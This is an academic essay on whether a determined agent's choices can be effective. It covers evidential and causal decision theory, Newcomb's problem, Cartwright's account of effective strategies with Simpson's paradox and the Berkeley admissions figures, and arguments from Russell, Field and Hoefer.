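# Determinism and Effective Choice: Can a Determined Agent's Choice Make a Difference?

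## Determinism, options and two theories of rational choice

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every other time. If it is true, the past and the laws already settle what each person will do. People choose one act over another because they expect it to work better, but under determinism only one of those acts was ever lawfully possible, so it is unclear what it could mean for one of them to work and another to fail. This puzzle belongs partly to metaphysics and partly to decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, remark that philosophers have discussed what determinism means for freedom and responsibility much more than what it means for rational choice.

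A smoker is deciding this evening whether to stop. She wants to live longer and believes her doctors when they tell her that stopping would help. If her world is deterministic and she will in fact stop, then the state of her world a billion years ago already fixed her decision. Hoefer (2004) observes that a state so remote entails today's events just as well as yesterday's state does, although it contains nothing we would ordinarily call a cause of them. Can stopping still be a way for her to live longer? If so, what makes it one, when the laws never allowed her to light another cigarette this evening?

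### What determinism claims

The most exact definition of determinism in common use comes from David Lewis's *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979). A possible world is a complete way that things might have been. Lewis counts a system of laws as deterministic when any two possible worlds that obey it perfectly are "alike always or never", meaning that they either match exactly throughout their histories or do not match exactly over any stretch of them. Two such worlds cannot share a past and then diverge this evening. So if the smoker stops, any world with the same laws in which she goes on smoking also differs from hers last year and a billion years ago.

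Many writers prefer to define determinism by entailment. On this definition, a complete description of the world at any one time, together with a complete statement of the laws, entails a complete description of the world at any other time. The difference between this definition and Lewis's does not matter in the smoker's case, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003), Lewis's is stronger, since every world that is deterministic in his sense is also deterministic by the entailment definition, but not vice versa.

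Neither definition gives time a direction. In the textbook case, a world of particles under Newton's laws, the positions and velocities at one instant fix where the particles were as well as where they will be. In *Causation*, Tomkow and Vihvelin use this feature to argue that lawful sufficiency is not enough for causation. If we describe the total state, a billion years ago, of every lawful world in which the smoker stops this evening, and join the descriptions with "or", we get a proposition about the remote past that is true in exactly those lawful worlds in which she stops. Her stopping and that ancient condition are therefore lawfully equivalent, and each guarantees the other. Yet nobody would conclude that she brings the ancient condition about by putting out her cigarette. If lawful sufficiency were enough for causation, there would be backward causation everywhere.

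Determinism does not imply fatalism, although people often confuse the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* describes fatalism as the thesis that events are destined to occur no matter what we do. A fatalist about the smoker believes that she will die at sixty whether she stops or not. Determinism allows that she will live to ninety partly because she stops this evening.

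Determinism is also different from predictability. Whether determinism is true depends on what the laws are, not on whether any finite being could know them or calculate with them. Prediction does not require determinism either. A friend who knows the smoker well may guess her decision correctly nearly every time, even if the laws leave some things to chance.

Determinism does not imply that irresistible desires cause all our actions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on incompatibilism points out. One smoker's craving may overwhelm every resolution she makes, while another smoker weighs her health against her pleasure and acts on the result. In a deterministic world, the past fixes what both of them do, but a craving compels only the first.

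Whether our world is deterministic is still an open question. Some people think quantum physics has refuted determinism, and others disagree. The puzzle about choice arises either way, because a person who thinks determinism might be true still has to decide what to do.

### Effective, free and responsible

Three questions about the smoker are easily confused. The first is whether her choice is effective, that is, whether stopping promotes a longer life or is merely correlated with one. The second is whether the choice is free, which is usually understood to require that she was able to do otherwise. The third is whether she is responsible for it, so that she would deserve credit for stopping or blame for continuing. What follows is about effectiveness, and discusses freedom and responsibility only where an argument about effectiveness depends on them.

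Whether a choice makes a difference is a separate question from whether the chooser is free or morally responsible. A dog gets fed by walking to its bowl, but hardly anyone thinks the dog is morally responsible. An incompatibilist, someone who holds that determinism rules out free will, can accept that human choices have effects in a deterministic world and still deny that anyone there is free. A person may also be responsible without being able to do otherwise. In a 1969 thought experiment, Harry Frankfurt described a man, Jones, who makes a decision for his own reasons while a powerful onlooker, Black, is ready to intervene if Jones is about to decide differently. Black never needs to intervene. Many readers judged that Jones was responsible even though he could not have done otherwise, and philosophers still argue about whether they were right.

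According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on incompatibilism, compatibilists and incompatibilists mostly agree that a determined agent's choices can be effective, because deliberation and choice are among the causes of what happens next. If I raise my hand because I chose to, then, other things being equal, my hand would have stayed down had I not chosen to raise it. Both sides therefore mostly reject the picture given in 1770 by the French materialist Holbach, who compared a human being to a swimmer whom the current carries along whether he consents or not.

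That is a good answer to Holbach, but it depends heavily on the words "other things being equal". In a deterministic world other things cannot all be equal, because a world with the same laws and a different choice differs at every earlier time. Anyone who claims that stopping makes a difference must therefore say what stays fixed while the choice varies. Lewis at least makes clear what kind of difference is at issue. The smoker makes the future the way it will be, and it would have been some other way had she acted differently. She does not change it from one state into another, which would make no sense. The comparison is between the actual course of events and merely possible ones, and Cartwright (1979) argues that causal laws separate the strategies that pass such a test from those that do not.

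### Expected utility and the word "if"

Decision theory makes the question precise. An option is an act that the agent treats as open to her while she deliberates. The smoker has two options, to stop smoking or to continue. An option together with a state of the world yields an outcome. The agent's utility function u measures how much she values each outcome, and her credence function C measures how strongly she believes each proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each one is if she takes the option. She should take an option with the highest expected utility.

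The weights have to vary with the act, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he should not study. Fatalists argue in the same way. The student overlooks the fact that studying makes passing more likely. Suppose that passing is worth 10 to him, that studying lowers his utility by 1, and that his probability of passing is 0.9 if he studies and 0.3 if he does not. Then the expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, and that of not studying is 0.3 × 10 = 3.

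But "the probability of passing if he studies" has two readings. On one of them it is a conditional probability, the credence that he gives to passing on the supposition that he learns he has studied. Evidential decision theory (EDT) builds on this reading, and ranks an act A by

V(A) = Σ C(S | A) · u(A & S), summed over the possible states S,

where C(S | A) is C(S & A) divided by C(A). V measures how good the world can be expected to be, given that the agent does A. One can think of it as the value of A as a piece of news.

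News and influence are different things, however. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads, and it does nothing to bring the next toss about. Causal decision theory (CDT) therefore ranks an act by what it can be expected to bring about. The theory has several versions. Lewis's, which he published in 1981, uses the formula

U(A) = Σ C(K) · u(o(A, K)), summed over the dependency hypotheses K,

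in which o(A, K) is the outcome that A would bring about if K were true.

A dependency hypothesis is a complete hypothesis about which outcome each option would bring about. It amounts to a set of counterfactuals, one for each option. If the smoker cares about whether she lives long or dies early, her two options and two outcomes allow four such hypotheses:

| | If she stopped | If she went on |
|---|---|---|
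| K1 | long life | early death |
| K2 | long life | long life |
| K3 | early death | early death |
| K4 | early death | long life |

Let a long life be worth 100 to her, an early death 0, and the pleasure of smoking an extra 5. Stopping then has a causal expected utility of 100 × (C(K1) + C(K2)), and going on has one of 100 × (C(K2) + C(K4)) + 5. The two hypotheses on which her act makes no difference to the length of her life, K2 and K3, drop out of the comparison. She should stop exactly when C(K1) exceeds C(K4) by more than 0.05. (Real smoking only changes the chances of an early death, and Lewis provides for this by letting the counterfactuals specify chances.)

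Two features of the formula matter under determinism. First, the weight C(K) does not depend on the act, because each K already includes all of the act's influence. Second, every row of the table has an entry for each option, so in a deterministic world every row includes a counterfactual about an act that the past and the laws rule out.

EDT and CDT agree about the student, and about the smoker as long as she believes her doctors. They disagree if she instead believes that one gene disposes people both to smoke and to die early, and that smoking itself is harmless. Armendt's dissertation *Rational Decision Theory* (1983) lists this case, Fisher's smoking gene problem, among the best-known counterexamples to evidential theories. If she is sure of this explanation, she divides all her credence between K2 and K3, and under CDT she should go on smoking for the 5 units of pleasure. Suppose she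 also thinks that 80% of those who stop live long, compared with 40% of those who go on. Then V(stop) is 80 and V(go on) is 45, so under EDT she should stop, even though stopping would not lengthen her life.

Some defenders of EDT reply that the smoker can already feel the craving the gene produces, so she learns nothing further about her genes from her decision. This reply works for agents who know their own motives well, but not every smoker does.

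### Newcomb's problem

The standard case used to separate the two theories comes from Robert Nozick, who published it in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a predictor put the million in the opaque box if he predicted that she would one-box, and left it empty if he predicted that she would two-box. His predictions are 99% reliable, and she knows all of this.

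| | Opaque box empty | Opaque box full |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Let utility go by dollars, and let the agent be 99% confident that the prediction is right whichever act she turns out to do. For EDT the sums are

V(one-box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(two-box) = 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

and she should take one box. The predictor need not be anywhere near so good. One-boxing comes out ahead under EDT as soon as his reliability exceeds 50.05%.

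For CDT, each column of the table is a dependency hypothesis. If the opaque box is empty, she would get nothing by one-boxing and $1,000 by two-boxing; if it is full, she would get $1,000,000 or $1,001,000. Nothing she does now affects what the predictor did yesterday. If p is her credence that the box is full, U(one-box) is 1,000,000p and U(two-box) is 1,000,000p + 1,000. Two-boxing has the higher utility by 1,000 for any p, and the predictor's reliability does not affect the comparison.

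One-boxers object that people who follow CDT leave with a thousand dollars, while people who follow EDT leave with a million. Causal theorists agree but deny that this counts against CDT. They reply that the predictor has set up a situation that rewards irrationality, and that each rich one-boxer still turned down an available $1,000. They can also agree that it would be wise to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes his prediction, but they think that once the boxes are filled, an agent can take the extra thousand without losing anything.

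The dispute is sharper if the predictor is infallible. Some philosophers hold that the agent then chooses only between a million and a thousand, since the other two outcomes in the table will certainly not occur. Howard Sobel and other causal theorists answer that even in this case the one-boxer would have done better by taking both boxes. Their answer requires "if she took both, she would get $1,001,000" to be true and to count in deliberation, although she is certain that no one will ever take both boxes and find the million there. Determinism raises a similar problem for the smoker's ordinary counterfactuals. Stopping prolongs her life only if it is true that she would die earlier if she went on smoking, but the state of the world a billion years ago had already ruled out her going on.

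## What makes a strategy effective

Knowing what separates an effective strategy from a mere correlation makes it easier to see what determinism threatens. Cartwright (1979) begins *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* with a letter from TIAA, which insures college teachers. The company admitted that owning one of its policies would not make her live longer, but added that its policyholders do live longer, on average, than the customers of insurers that serve the general public. Cartwright (2009) explains in *How To Do Things With Causes* that professors tend to have healthy habits and good basic health, which lengthen their lives. Among people with the same habits and health, college teachers live no longer than others.

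Her other case is malaria. As she tells the story, French canal builders in Central America discovered that spraying oil on the swamps stopped the disease from spreading, and that burying contaminated blankets did not. This was true regardless of their theories, how badly they wanted to be rid of malaria, or what the oil cost. Whether spraying works is an objective fact, though an agent needs utilities to decide whether it is worth the money.

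A strategy can fail even when it has excellent statistics behind it. Eagle (2023), in *Causal Fictionalism*, contrasts two failures. Wearing a tin foil hat is useless against mind reading, and there is no correlation to suggest otherwise. In Melanesia during the Second World War, however, new airstrips and deliveries of clothing and medicine really did go together. People who built mock airstrips in the hope of further deliveries got nothing from them, because the airstrips and the deliveries had had a common cause. (Eagle grants that the real anthropology is more complicated.)

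### Conditions for causes and for strategies

The simplest statistical test would count a strategy S as effective for a goal G whenever P(G | S) is greater than P(G). Buying a TIAA policy passes this test. The same trouble affects the idea that a cause raises the probability of its effect, since a cause may keep company with something that works against it. Cartwright repairs both ideas by holding the other causal factors fixed. For causes, her condition is

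CC: C causes E if and only if P(E | C & K) > P(E | K), for every K.

Each K specifies whether each of the other causal factors for E is present or absent. In words, a cause raises the probability of its effect under every combination of the other causal factors. The list must include everything else that causes or prevents E, and nothing irrelevant to E. It must also leave out whatever C itself brings about. If smoking harms the heart by narrowing the arteries, comparing smokers only with non-smokers whose arteries are equally narrow would hide the harm. Cartwright concedes that this exclusion is too strong, because it also leaves out narrowing that smoking did not cause.

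CC is demanding because it requires a cause to raise the probability of its effect in every situation. Acid and alkali poisons can each kill, but a person who swallows both may come to no harm, so swallowing acid does not always raise the probability of death. Cartwright answers that the cause of death is swallowing acid without alkali. She denies that such qualifications would let anything count as a cause, since there must be a further causal factor that distinguishes the exceptions, and often there is none. She also relaxes CC to allow situations in which E is certain with or without C, provided that E is not certain in all situations.

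For strategies, she averages over the possible arrangements:

SC: S is an effective strategy for G in situation L if and only if Σ P(G | S & K) · P(K) > Σ P(G | K) · P(K), where both sums run over every K consistent with L.

The left side is the probability of reaching the goal by the strategy, with each arrangement of the other factors weighted by its prior probability. The right side is the probability of the goal in L as things stand. If the agent's situation already settles which arrangement K holds, only the comparison within that K matters. For example, drinking the acid may be an effective way to stay alive for someone who has just swallowed the alkali. If C causes E according to CC, bringing about C is an effective strategy for E in any situation. But a strategy can satisfy SC by raising the probability of the goal in most arrangements while lowering it in a few.

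SC and the simple test use different weights. The ordinary conditional probability P(G | S) is also an average over the Ks, but its weights are P(K | S), how often each arrangement occurs among people who follow the strategy. TIAA's customers are mostly healthy, so under the simple test the effect of their health counts as an effect of the policy. If S is uncorrelated with the other causal factors, the weights are the same and the two tests give the same result.

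Lewis's formula for causal decision theory also uses weights that do not depend on the act, and Cartwright notes that SC has the same structure as a formula Brian Skyrms proposed for Newcomb's problem. But Lewis's Ks consist of counterfactuals and hers of ordinary facts, such as whether a person exercises. She counts this as an advantage because statisticians know how to estimate the probabilities of ordinary events, but in 1979 nobody had a method for measuring the probability of a counterfactual. She therefore proposes to judge theories of counterfactuals by whether they agree with SC.

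### Smokers who exercise

Cartwright describes a population in which smoking causes heart disease, yet smokers have less of it because so many of them exercise. She gives no figures, so suppose that half the population smokes, that 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers exercise, and that exercise is the only other factor that affects heart disease. Suppose also that the rates of heart disease are as follows:

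| | Exercise | No exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 15% | 50% |
| Non-smokers | 10% | 40% |

The raw rates are

P(disease | smoking) = 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.185

P(disease | no smoking) = 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.37

Smokers could have half as much heart disease as non-smokers even if smoking raised the risk of heart disease both for people who exercise and for people who don't. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

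To apply CC, we need the overall rate of heart disease for each column. Nine in ten people who exercise smoke, so their overall rate is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.10, or 14.5%, and smoking raises it to 15%. Among people who do not exercise, the overall rate is 41%, and smoking raises it to 50%. Smoking therefore causes heart disease according to CC.

Half the population exercises, so for SC each arrangement has a weight of 0.5:

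Σ P(disease | smoking & K) · P(K) = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.325

Σ P(disease | K) · P(K) = 0.5 × 0.145 + 0.5 × 0.41 = 0.2775

Smoking raises the probability of disease from 27.75% to 32.5%, and the same calculation for not smoking gives 25%. A person who took up smoking because of the raw rates would not also start exercising as smokers do.

### Admissions at Berkeley

SC gives the right answer about smoking only because we held exercise fixed. Real data can be divided in many other ways, and Cartwright uses a dispute about graduate admissions at Berkeley to argue that statistics alone do not determine which division to use. According to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied, and the university accepted 44% of the men and 35% of the women. Critics accused it of discriminating against women. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell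 then looked at the 85 departments separately and found that most accepted women at about the same rate as men, and some at a higher rate. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* gives the figures for the six largest departments.

| Department | Share of men admitted | Share of women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
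| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

About half of these men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, but only 7% of the women did. If we weight each department by its share of all applicants, as SC would, the admission rate is about 39% for men and 43% for women.

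Suppose the university had defended itself by showing that the gap disappears when applicants are sorted by how well they roller skate. Nobody would accept this defence, even if the arithmetic were just as good. We accept the division by department because we already believe that applying to a crowded department causes rejections, and we do not believe that roller skating ability does. We can reverse any association between two variables by dividing the population by a third variable that is correlated in the right way with both. If irrelevant divisions counted, someone could overturn almost any true causal law by finding a suitable division. The Ks must therefore cover all the causal factors and nothing else.

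Berkeley fits CC less neatly than Cartwright suggests. If being a woman influences an applicant's choice of department, then the department is an effect of the supposed cause, and Cartwright's rule would leave it out of K. The raw figures would then be the right ones for asking whether being a woman lowers an applicant's chances by any route. But the critics were accusing the people who made the admissions decisions, and to test that accusation it makes sense to hold the department fixed. Either way, we have to know something about what causes what before we can choose the figures.

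The smoking example shows the same thing if we change the causal story but keep the probabilities. Suppose that shops sell cigarettes only inside gyms, and that people who go there to buy them end up exercising. Exercise is now an effect of smoking, so it no longer belongs in K, and the raw rates become the right guide. In this population, taking up smoking would protect the heart by leading people to exercise, so the good advice is the opposite of what it was in the original story.

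Cartwright concludes from cases of this kind that causal laws cannot be reduced to laws of association, which state only how often things occur together. CC does not reduce them, since causal notions appear on both sides of it. We also need causal laws, which Bertrand Russell had proposed to do without, because the difference between effective and ineffective strategies is objective and cannot be drawn without them.

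### A Humean reply

Humeans, who take their name from David Hume, hold that laws and causes are just patterns in what actually happens. They can reply that sorting applicants by whether they roller skate would make no difference if we used true probabilities instead of observed frequencies. Finite data always contain accidental correlations, and someone who sorts applicants in enough ways will eventually find a reversal. Cartwright answers that many of the correlations we want to dismiss are stable over time and across random samples, and pass any reasonable statistical test. Anyone who calls these correlations false needs an account of true probability on which they are false, and anyone who relied on causal laws to give that account would concede her point.

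In *Humean Effective Strategies*, Hoefer (2003) defends a Humean view of objective probability and argues that effective strategies do not require causal laws as a basic ingredient of the world. He relies on Cartwright's own idea of a nomological machine, an arrangement of parts stable enough that its working produces regular relations between inputs and outputs. Toasters and seeds are examples. In *The Third Way on Objective Probability*, Hoefer (2007) holds that objective chances depend on the totality of actual events, so two worlds with exactly the same events would have the same chances.

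In the insurance case, the reply would be roughly that a human body is a fairly stable arrangement of organs, and that smoke, food and exercise affect its health at fairly stable rates. Signing an insurance form plays no part in how the body works. Describing the body and the chances that go with it would then be enough to explain why stopping smoking lengthens life and buying a policy does not, without adding a causal law.

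Chances alone do not determine whether a strategy is effective. The chance of a long life given a TIAA policy may be as objective as the chance of a long life given that one stops smoking, and the gym story shows that the same chances can go with opposite advice. The difference between good and bad strategies lies in the machine, so a Humean needs an account of machines that does not rely on basic causal facts. Such an account is hard to give. Eagle quotes James Woodward's definition of a mechanism, on which the parts obey generalizations that stay invariant under interventions. An intervention sets a variable in a way that cuts its links to its usual causes, so the definition already relies on causation.

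Hoefer, however, rejects only primitive causal laws. A Humean can accept that machines involve causation and add that the causal facts follow from the arrangement of the parts, the laws of physics and the chances. The gym story does not refute this, because the two populations have the same rates of smoking, exercise and disease but differ in many other ways, such as where the shops sell cigarettes. Cartwright's cases show that a short list of correlations does not fix the causal laws, but not that a complete description of a world's history would also fail to fix them.

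Explaining what makes a strategy effective also requires objective chances, not just the laws of physics. Eagle points out that the laws allow many situations in which some outside process lets mosquitoes through a net. We call nets effective against malaria because we think such interference is unlikely. But Humean chances are hard to use as a guide. *The Tension in Humeanism* objects that only someone who could see the entire pattern of events would fully know them, while the people who need them know only part of the past. A Humean can reply that the part we have seen is evidence about the rest. That may be enough to explain what makes a strategy effective, but it leaves open why agents are entitled to trust the evidence.

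### Testing a cause and using it

Cartwright later moved some way towards Hoefer's view. In her 2009 address she calls her original argument "badly flawed", although she still accepts its conclusion. She now thinks CC is a good test of whether C causes E, because it compares cases that differ only in C and its effects. But people who act to get results usually change other things as well. California, for example, reduced school class sizes across the whole state in a short time. There were not enough qualified teachers or classrooms, and the resulting harm offset the benefit of smaller classes, so reading scores did not rise as intended.

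Cartwright therefore replaces the old comparison with

SE: P′(R | A & L) > P(R | not-A & K),

where R is the desired result, A is the act, K is the situation without the act, and L is the situation that will obtain once the agent has acted. P′ is a new probability function, because the act may change the causal laws themselves. She adds that a correlation can be a reliable guide without being causal. Her husband, the philosopher Stuart Hampshire, was retiring from Oxford and considering a job at Stanford when he told her that he would live longer if he bought TIAA insurance. She thinks he was right, because he would have bought it by becoming a professor in California.

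Hampshire's case weakens the old distinction less than Cartwright suggests. If he had taken the job and declined the policy, he would have lived just as long. The move was the effective strategy, and the policy was a reliable sign of it. The California case is a more serious problem for SC, which gives each K the weight it had before anyone acted and so assumes that the act does not change the other factors. Cartwright proposes studying the machine behind a regularity to learn what will stay fixed when we act on it. She still disagrees with Humeans about what makes the machines work, because she attributes the machines' behaviour to the powers of their parts.

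SC also assumes that the factors in K leave open whether the agent will adopt the strategy, but in a deterministic world a sufficiently full description of those factors would settle this.

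## The argument that full determination leaves no effective strategies

If the factors in SC settle whether the agent adopts the strategy, SC depends on the probability of the goal in cases that the laws rule out. Bertrand Russell found a closely related difficulty in physics long before Cartwright wrote about strategies. In *On the Notion of Cause* (1912), he argued that the advanced sciences do not look for causes because there are none to find.

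### Why Russell found no causes in physics

Philosophers of Russell's time believed in a "law of causality". Russell reconstructs it as the claim that for any event there is a second event and an interval of time such that, whenever the first event occurs, the second follows after that interval. His example is a penny put into a ticket machine. An earthquake may upset the machine before the ticket comes out, so the penny alone does not ensure the ticket, and we have to add that nothing in the surroundings interferes. The more of the surroundings we include in the first event, the less likely that event is to recur, and once we have included everything, recurrence is so unlikely that the law is useless.

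Russell allows that some rough regularities may hold without exception. Perhaps a heavy enough stone, thrown fast enough, always breaks thin enough glass. But he denies that scientists in a mature field look for regularities like this. Astronomers use equations to calculate the positions, at any instant, of bodies that attract one another by gravity. He writes that nothing in such a system can be called a cause or an effect, and that "there is merely a formula".

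The formula has no direction in time, so the future determines the past in the same sense that the past determines the future. "Determine" here means only that some quantities are a function of others. Russell thinks causes seem to determine their effects in a special way because we describe effects vaguely. Many different things can cause a man's death, since "death" covers so much. But if the cause is a dose of arsenic and the effect is the whole state of the world five minutes later, the same cause can have many effects.

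The formula also relates each part of the universe to the state of the whole. Strictly speaking, the position of the moon makes a difference to how a stone falls. We can usually ignore such outside influences because some systems are "practically isolated", meaning we have reason to believe that nothing outside them will disturb them by more than a small margin. Russell treats "A causes B" as the simplest case of such a system. He thinks we are lucky to find one, because even under the same laws, B might not have followed A if the rest of the universe had been different.

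Human wishes fit the same account. Many wishes about the future come true, and Russell explains that a wish and its fulfilment often form a practically isolated system. But he also accepts that our present wishes could not have been different unless the past had been different, and infers that if they were different, the past would be different too. Philosophers call a claim like this, which makes an earlier event depend on a later one, a backtracking counterfactual. If Russell is right, the smoker who stops this evening would have had a different past if she had gone on smoking. It is then unclear what she should hold fixed when she asks what stopping will do for her.

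Ross and Spurrett (2007), in *Notions of Cause*, distinguish Russell's claim that physicists do not look for causes from his claim that philosophers should not tell them to. Neither claim implies that people trying to get something done could manage without causes. Russell later changed his mind, writing in 1927 that all science rests on "induction and causality" (quoted in Frisch 2020, *Notes to Causation in Physics*). Some philosophers still dispute his earlier account of physics, and *An Introduction to a Debate* defends the view that causation is central to the best fundamental theories. The problem for strategies, however, depends on the form of the laws, not on whether physicists need the word "cause".

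### What Field adds

Field (2003), in *Causation in a Physical World*, sets Russell's argument against Cartwright's. Russell thought the laws of fundamental physics were incompatible with causation as we ordinarily understand it. Cartwright agrees that these laws contain no information about causes, but she concludes that the theories are incomplete, because ordinary science, such as the search for the causes of cancer, could not do without causes. According to *Causal Realism and the Laws of Nature* (2022), Field considers reconciling the two arguments the central problem in the metaphysics of causation. That paper also notes the irony that Russell's main argument closely resembles one Cartwright has used against the truth of universal laws.

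Eagle, citing Field, works out how much of the past it takes to fix a single event in relativity theory. The event's past light cone contains every place and time from which an influence travelling no faster than light could have reached it. To fix the event, we need the state of a complete cross-section of that cone. Any complete cross-section will do, but part of one is not enough, because something could come from the missing part and interfere. For an event one hour from now, the cross-section through the present moment is a ball that extends beyond the orbit of Jupiter.

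The cross-section for the smoker's long life includes a cigarette going out, perhaps a signature on an insurance form, and certainly many houseflies. A calculation of how long she will live needs all of them. If everything in the cross-section helps to determine the outcome, nothing in the calculation distinguishes the part she could usefully change. Eagle (2007), in *Pragmatic Causation*, thinks this is worse than having too much to control, because someone who relied on physics alone would have no reason to act on the genuine causes rather than on things that merely failed to interfere.

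Hoefer (2004), in *Causality and Determinism*, reaches a similar result by asking whether large-scale events ever have sufficient conditions. Striking a dry match where there is oxygen does not guarantee a flame, because a gust of wind or a splash of water may put it out. We might rule these out by adding that circumstances are normal, but the microscopic arrangement of the match and the air may still prevent the match from lighting, even when every visible condition is right. If we also add that the microscopic conditions do not prevent a flame, then under deterministic laws this addition entails a flame by itself, so the striking is no longer a necessary part of the condition.

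Hoefer concludes that a deterministic world as complex as ours has no room for "genuine" causation, by which he means something stronger than fairly reliable regularity. He allows that there may be regularities stable enough for human purposes, which is enough to explain why people keep striking matches. But buying insurance from TIAA is also regularly associated with long life, and it is not an effective strategy for living longer. Explaining why one regularity supports a strategy and another does not therefore requires more than Hoefer's concession.

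### The Lazy Argument

People who worry that determinism makes choice pointless may have any of three arguments in mind. The oldest is the Lazy Argument, which ancient critics used against the Stoics. In Cicero's version, a sick man reasons that he is fated either to recover or not to recover, so there is no point in calling a doctor. The smoker's version runs as follows:

- L1. The past and the laws fix either that she will live long or that she will die early.
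- L2. If they fix that she will live long, she will live long whether or not she stops smoking.
- L3. If they fix that she will die early, she will die early whether or not she stops.
- L4. If the outcome will be the same whether or not she stops, stopping is useless.
- L5. So stopping is useless.

This argument fails. Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC and believed that fate settles everything, rejected the steps that correspond to L2 and L3. Fate may settle an outcome together with what leads to it. Laius may be fated to have a son, but he still has to sleep with a woman to have one, just as Milo needs an opponent to wrestle at Olympia. Similarly, the past may fix that the smoker stops this evening and lives to ninety, without fixing that she would live to ninety if she kept smoking. Russell makes the related point that determinism does not imply that a person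 will do something no matter how much she wishes to do otherwise.

Chrysippus's reply removes a bad reason for thinking that effort makes no difference, but it does not show when effort works. If a single gene causes both a smoker's resolve to stop and her long life, her long life is still fated together with her stopping, although stopping does nothing to prolong it. Chrysippus's examples persuade us because we already know how children are conceived and that wrestling takes two people.

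### The whole-state argument

The argument that comes from Russell and Field does not assume that the outcome would be the same whatever she did. It turns on how little the laws tell us about local acts:

- W1. An act is an effective strategy for a goal only if the laws distinguish it, among the events before the goal, as what brings the goal about.
- W2. The laws fix the goal only from a complete cross-section of its past.
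- W3. Every part of the cross-section helps to fix the goal, and no part is enough by itself.
- W4. So the laws do not distinguish the act from the other parts.
- W5. So the act is not an effective strategy.

The weak step is from W3 to W4. We may need to know about every part of a cross-section to be certain of the outcome, even if changing most of the parts would make no difference to it. We can take the complete state of the cross-section this evening and replace the patch in which the smoker puts out her cigarette with one in which she lights another. The laws apply to the altered state too, so we could in principle calculate what follows. We could do the same for the patch with the insurance form. If the first alteration shortens her life and the second does not, the laws imply a difference between the two acts.

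This test has two difficulties. One is that a tiny change may have enormous effects over many years, so altering the signature might, by a series of accidents, get her run over. Hoefer makes the same point about a phone call that woke his sister at four in the morning. We would expect a call one second later to have woken her too, but if we moved some event a billion years ago by one second, the present might be entirely different. To filter out such accidents, we need probabilities for the microscopic details as well as the laws, just as we did with the mosquito nets.

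The other difficulty is that if we run the laws backwards from the altered state, we get a history that differs from the actual one at every earlier time. To use the test, we have to suppose either that the smoker would have had this other history or that it does not matter, and both suppositions are controversial.

### The one-act argument

The controversy about the altered past leads to an argument that does not mention cross-sections at all:

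- O1. Stopping promotes a long life only if there is a fact about how long the smoker would live if she went on smoking.
- O2. There is such a fact only if some course of events obeys the actual laws, shares her actual past, and has her going on smoking.
- O3. If determinism is true and she will in fact stop, no course of events meets these conditions.
- O4. So stopping does not promote a long life.

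O3 follows from the definition of determinism, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject O1 or O2, and neither is absurd. O1 expresses the idea that making a difference requires a comparison. O2 expresses the idea that when we ask what an act would lead to, we should hold fixed whatever the agent cannot affect, which includes the past and the laws of nature.

The argument resembles a famous one in the free will debate, which Peter van Inwagen published in 1983 and called the consequence argument. He argued that if determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and events in the remote past. Neither the laws nor what happened before we were born is up to us, so their consequences, including our present acts, are not up to us either. This reasoning relies on the principle that, roughly, if nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about the fact that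 p leads to q, then nobody has a choice about q. Critics have found counterexamples to the original form of this principle, and van Inwagen later revised it.

Both arguments start from the same entailment, but van Inwagen concludes that the smoker lacks an ability, while the conclusion of the one-act argument is that there is no fact about what would happen if she acted differently. There is often a fact about what would happen if someone did something they are unable to do. A man in a locked cell cannot attend his daughter's wedding tomorrow, but it may be true that he would cry if he did. So even if the consequence argument is sound, the smoker's decision may still be what lengthens her life. The one-act argument does not rely on van Inwagen's principle about choice, so objections to that principle do not affect it.

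### A world with two possible pasts

A simple example shows how the one-act argument affects Cartwright's test. Suppose the laws allow only two complete past states, k1 and k2, each with probability one half. By law, k1 leads to both an act S and a goal G, and k2 leads to neither.

| Past state | Probability | Act S | Goal G |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| k2 | 0.5 | no | no |

SC tells us to compare two sums. The left side is

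P(G | S & k1) · P(k1) + P(G | S & k2) · P(k2)

The first term is 1 × 0.5. The second requires P(G | S & k2), which is P(G & S & k2) divided by P(S & k2). Both are zero, so the ratio is undefined, and so is the sum. Supposing that the agent's situation already includes k1 does not help. Under SC, S then counts as effective only if P(G | S & k1) is greater than P(G | k1), and it is not, because both are 1.

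We might leave k out instead. Then P(G | S) is 1 and P(G) is 0.5, so S raises the probability of G. But this is only the simple statistical test, which cannot distinguish between two different causal stories. Let S be stopping smoking and G a long life. In the first story, k1 causes the smoker to stop, and stopping clears her lungs and lengthens her life. In the second, k1 gives her a gene that makes her stop and also makes her live long, and her lungs would have recovered anyway. Stopping is effective only in the first story, but both stories fit the same two histories, the same probabilities and the same laws relating complete states.

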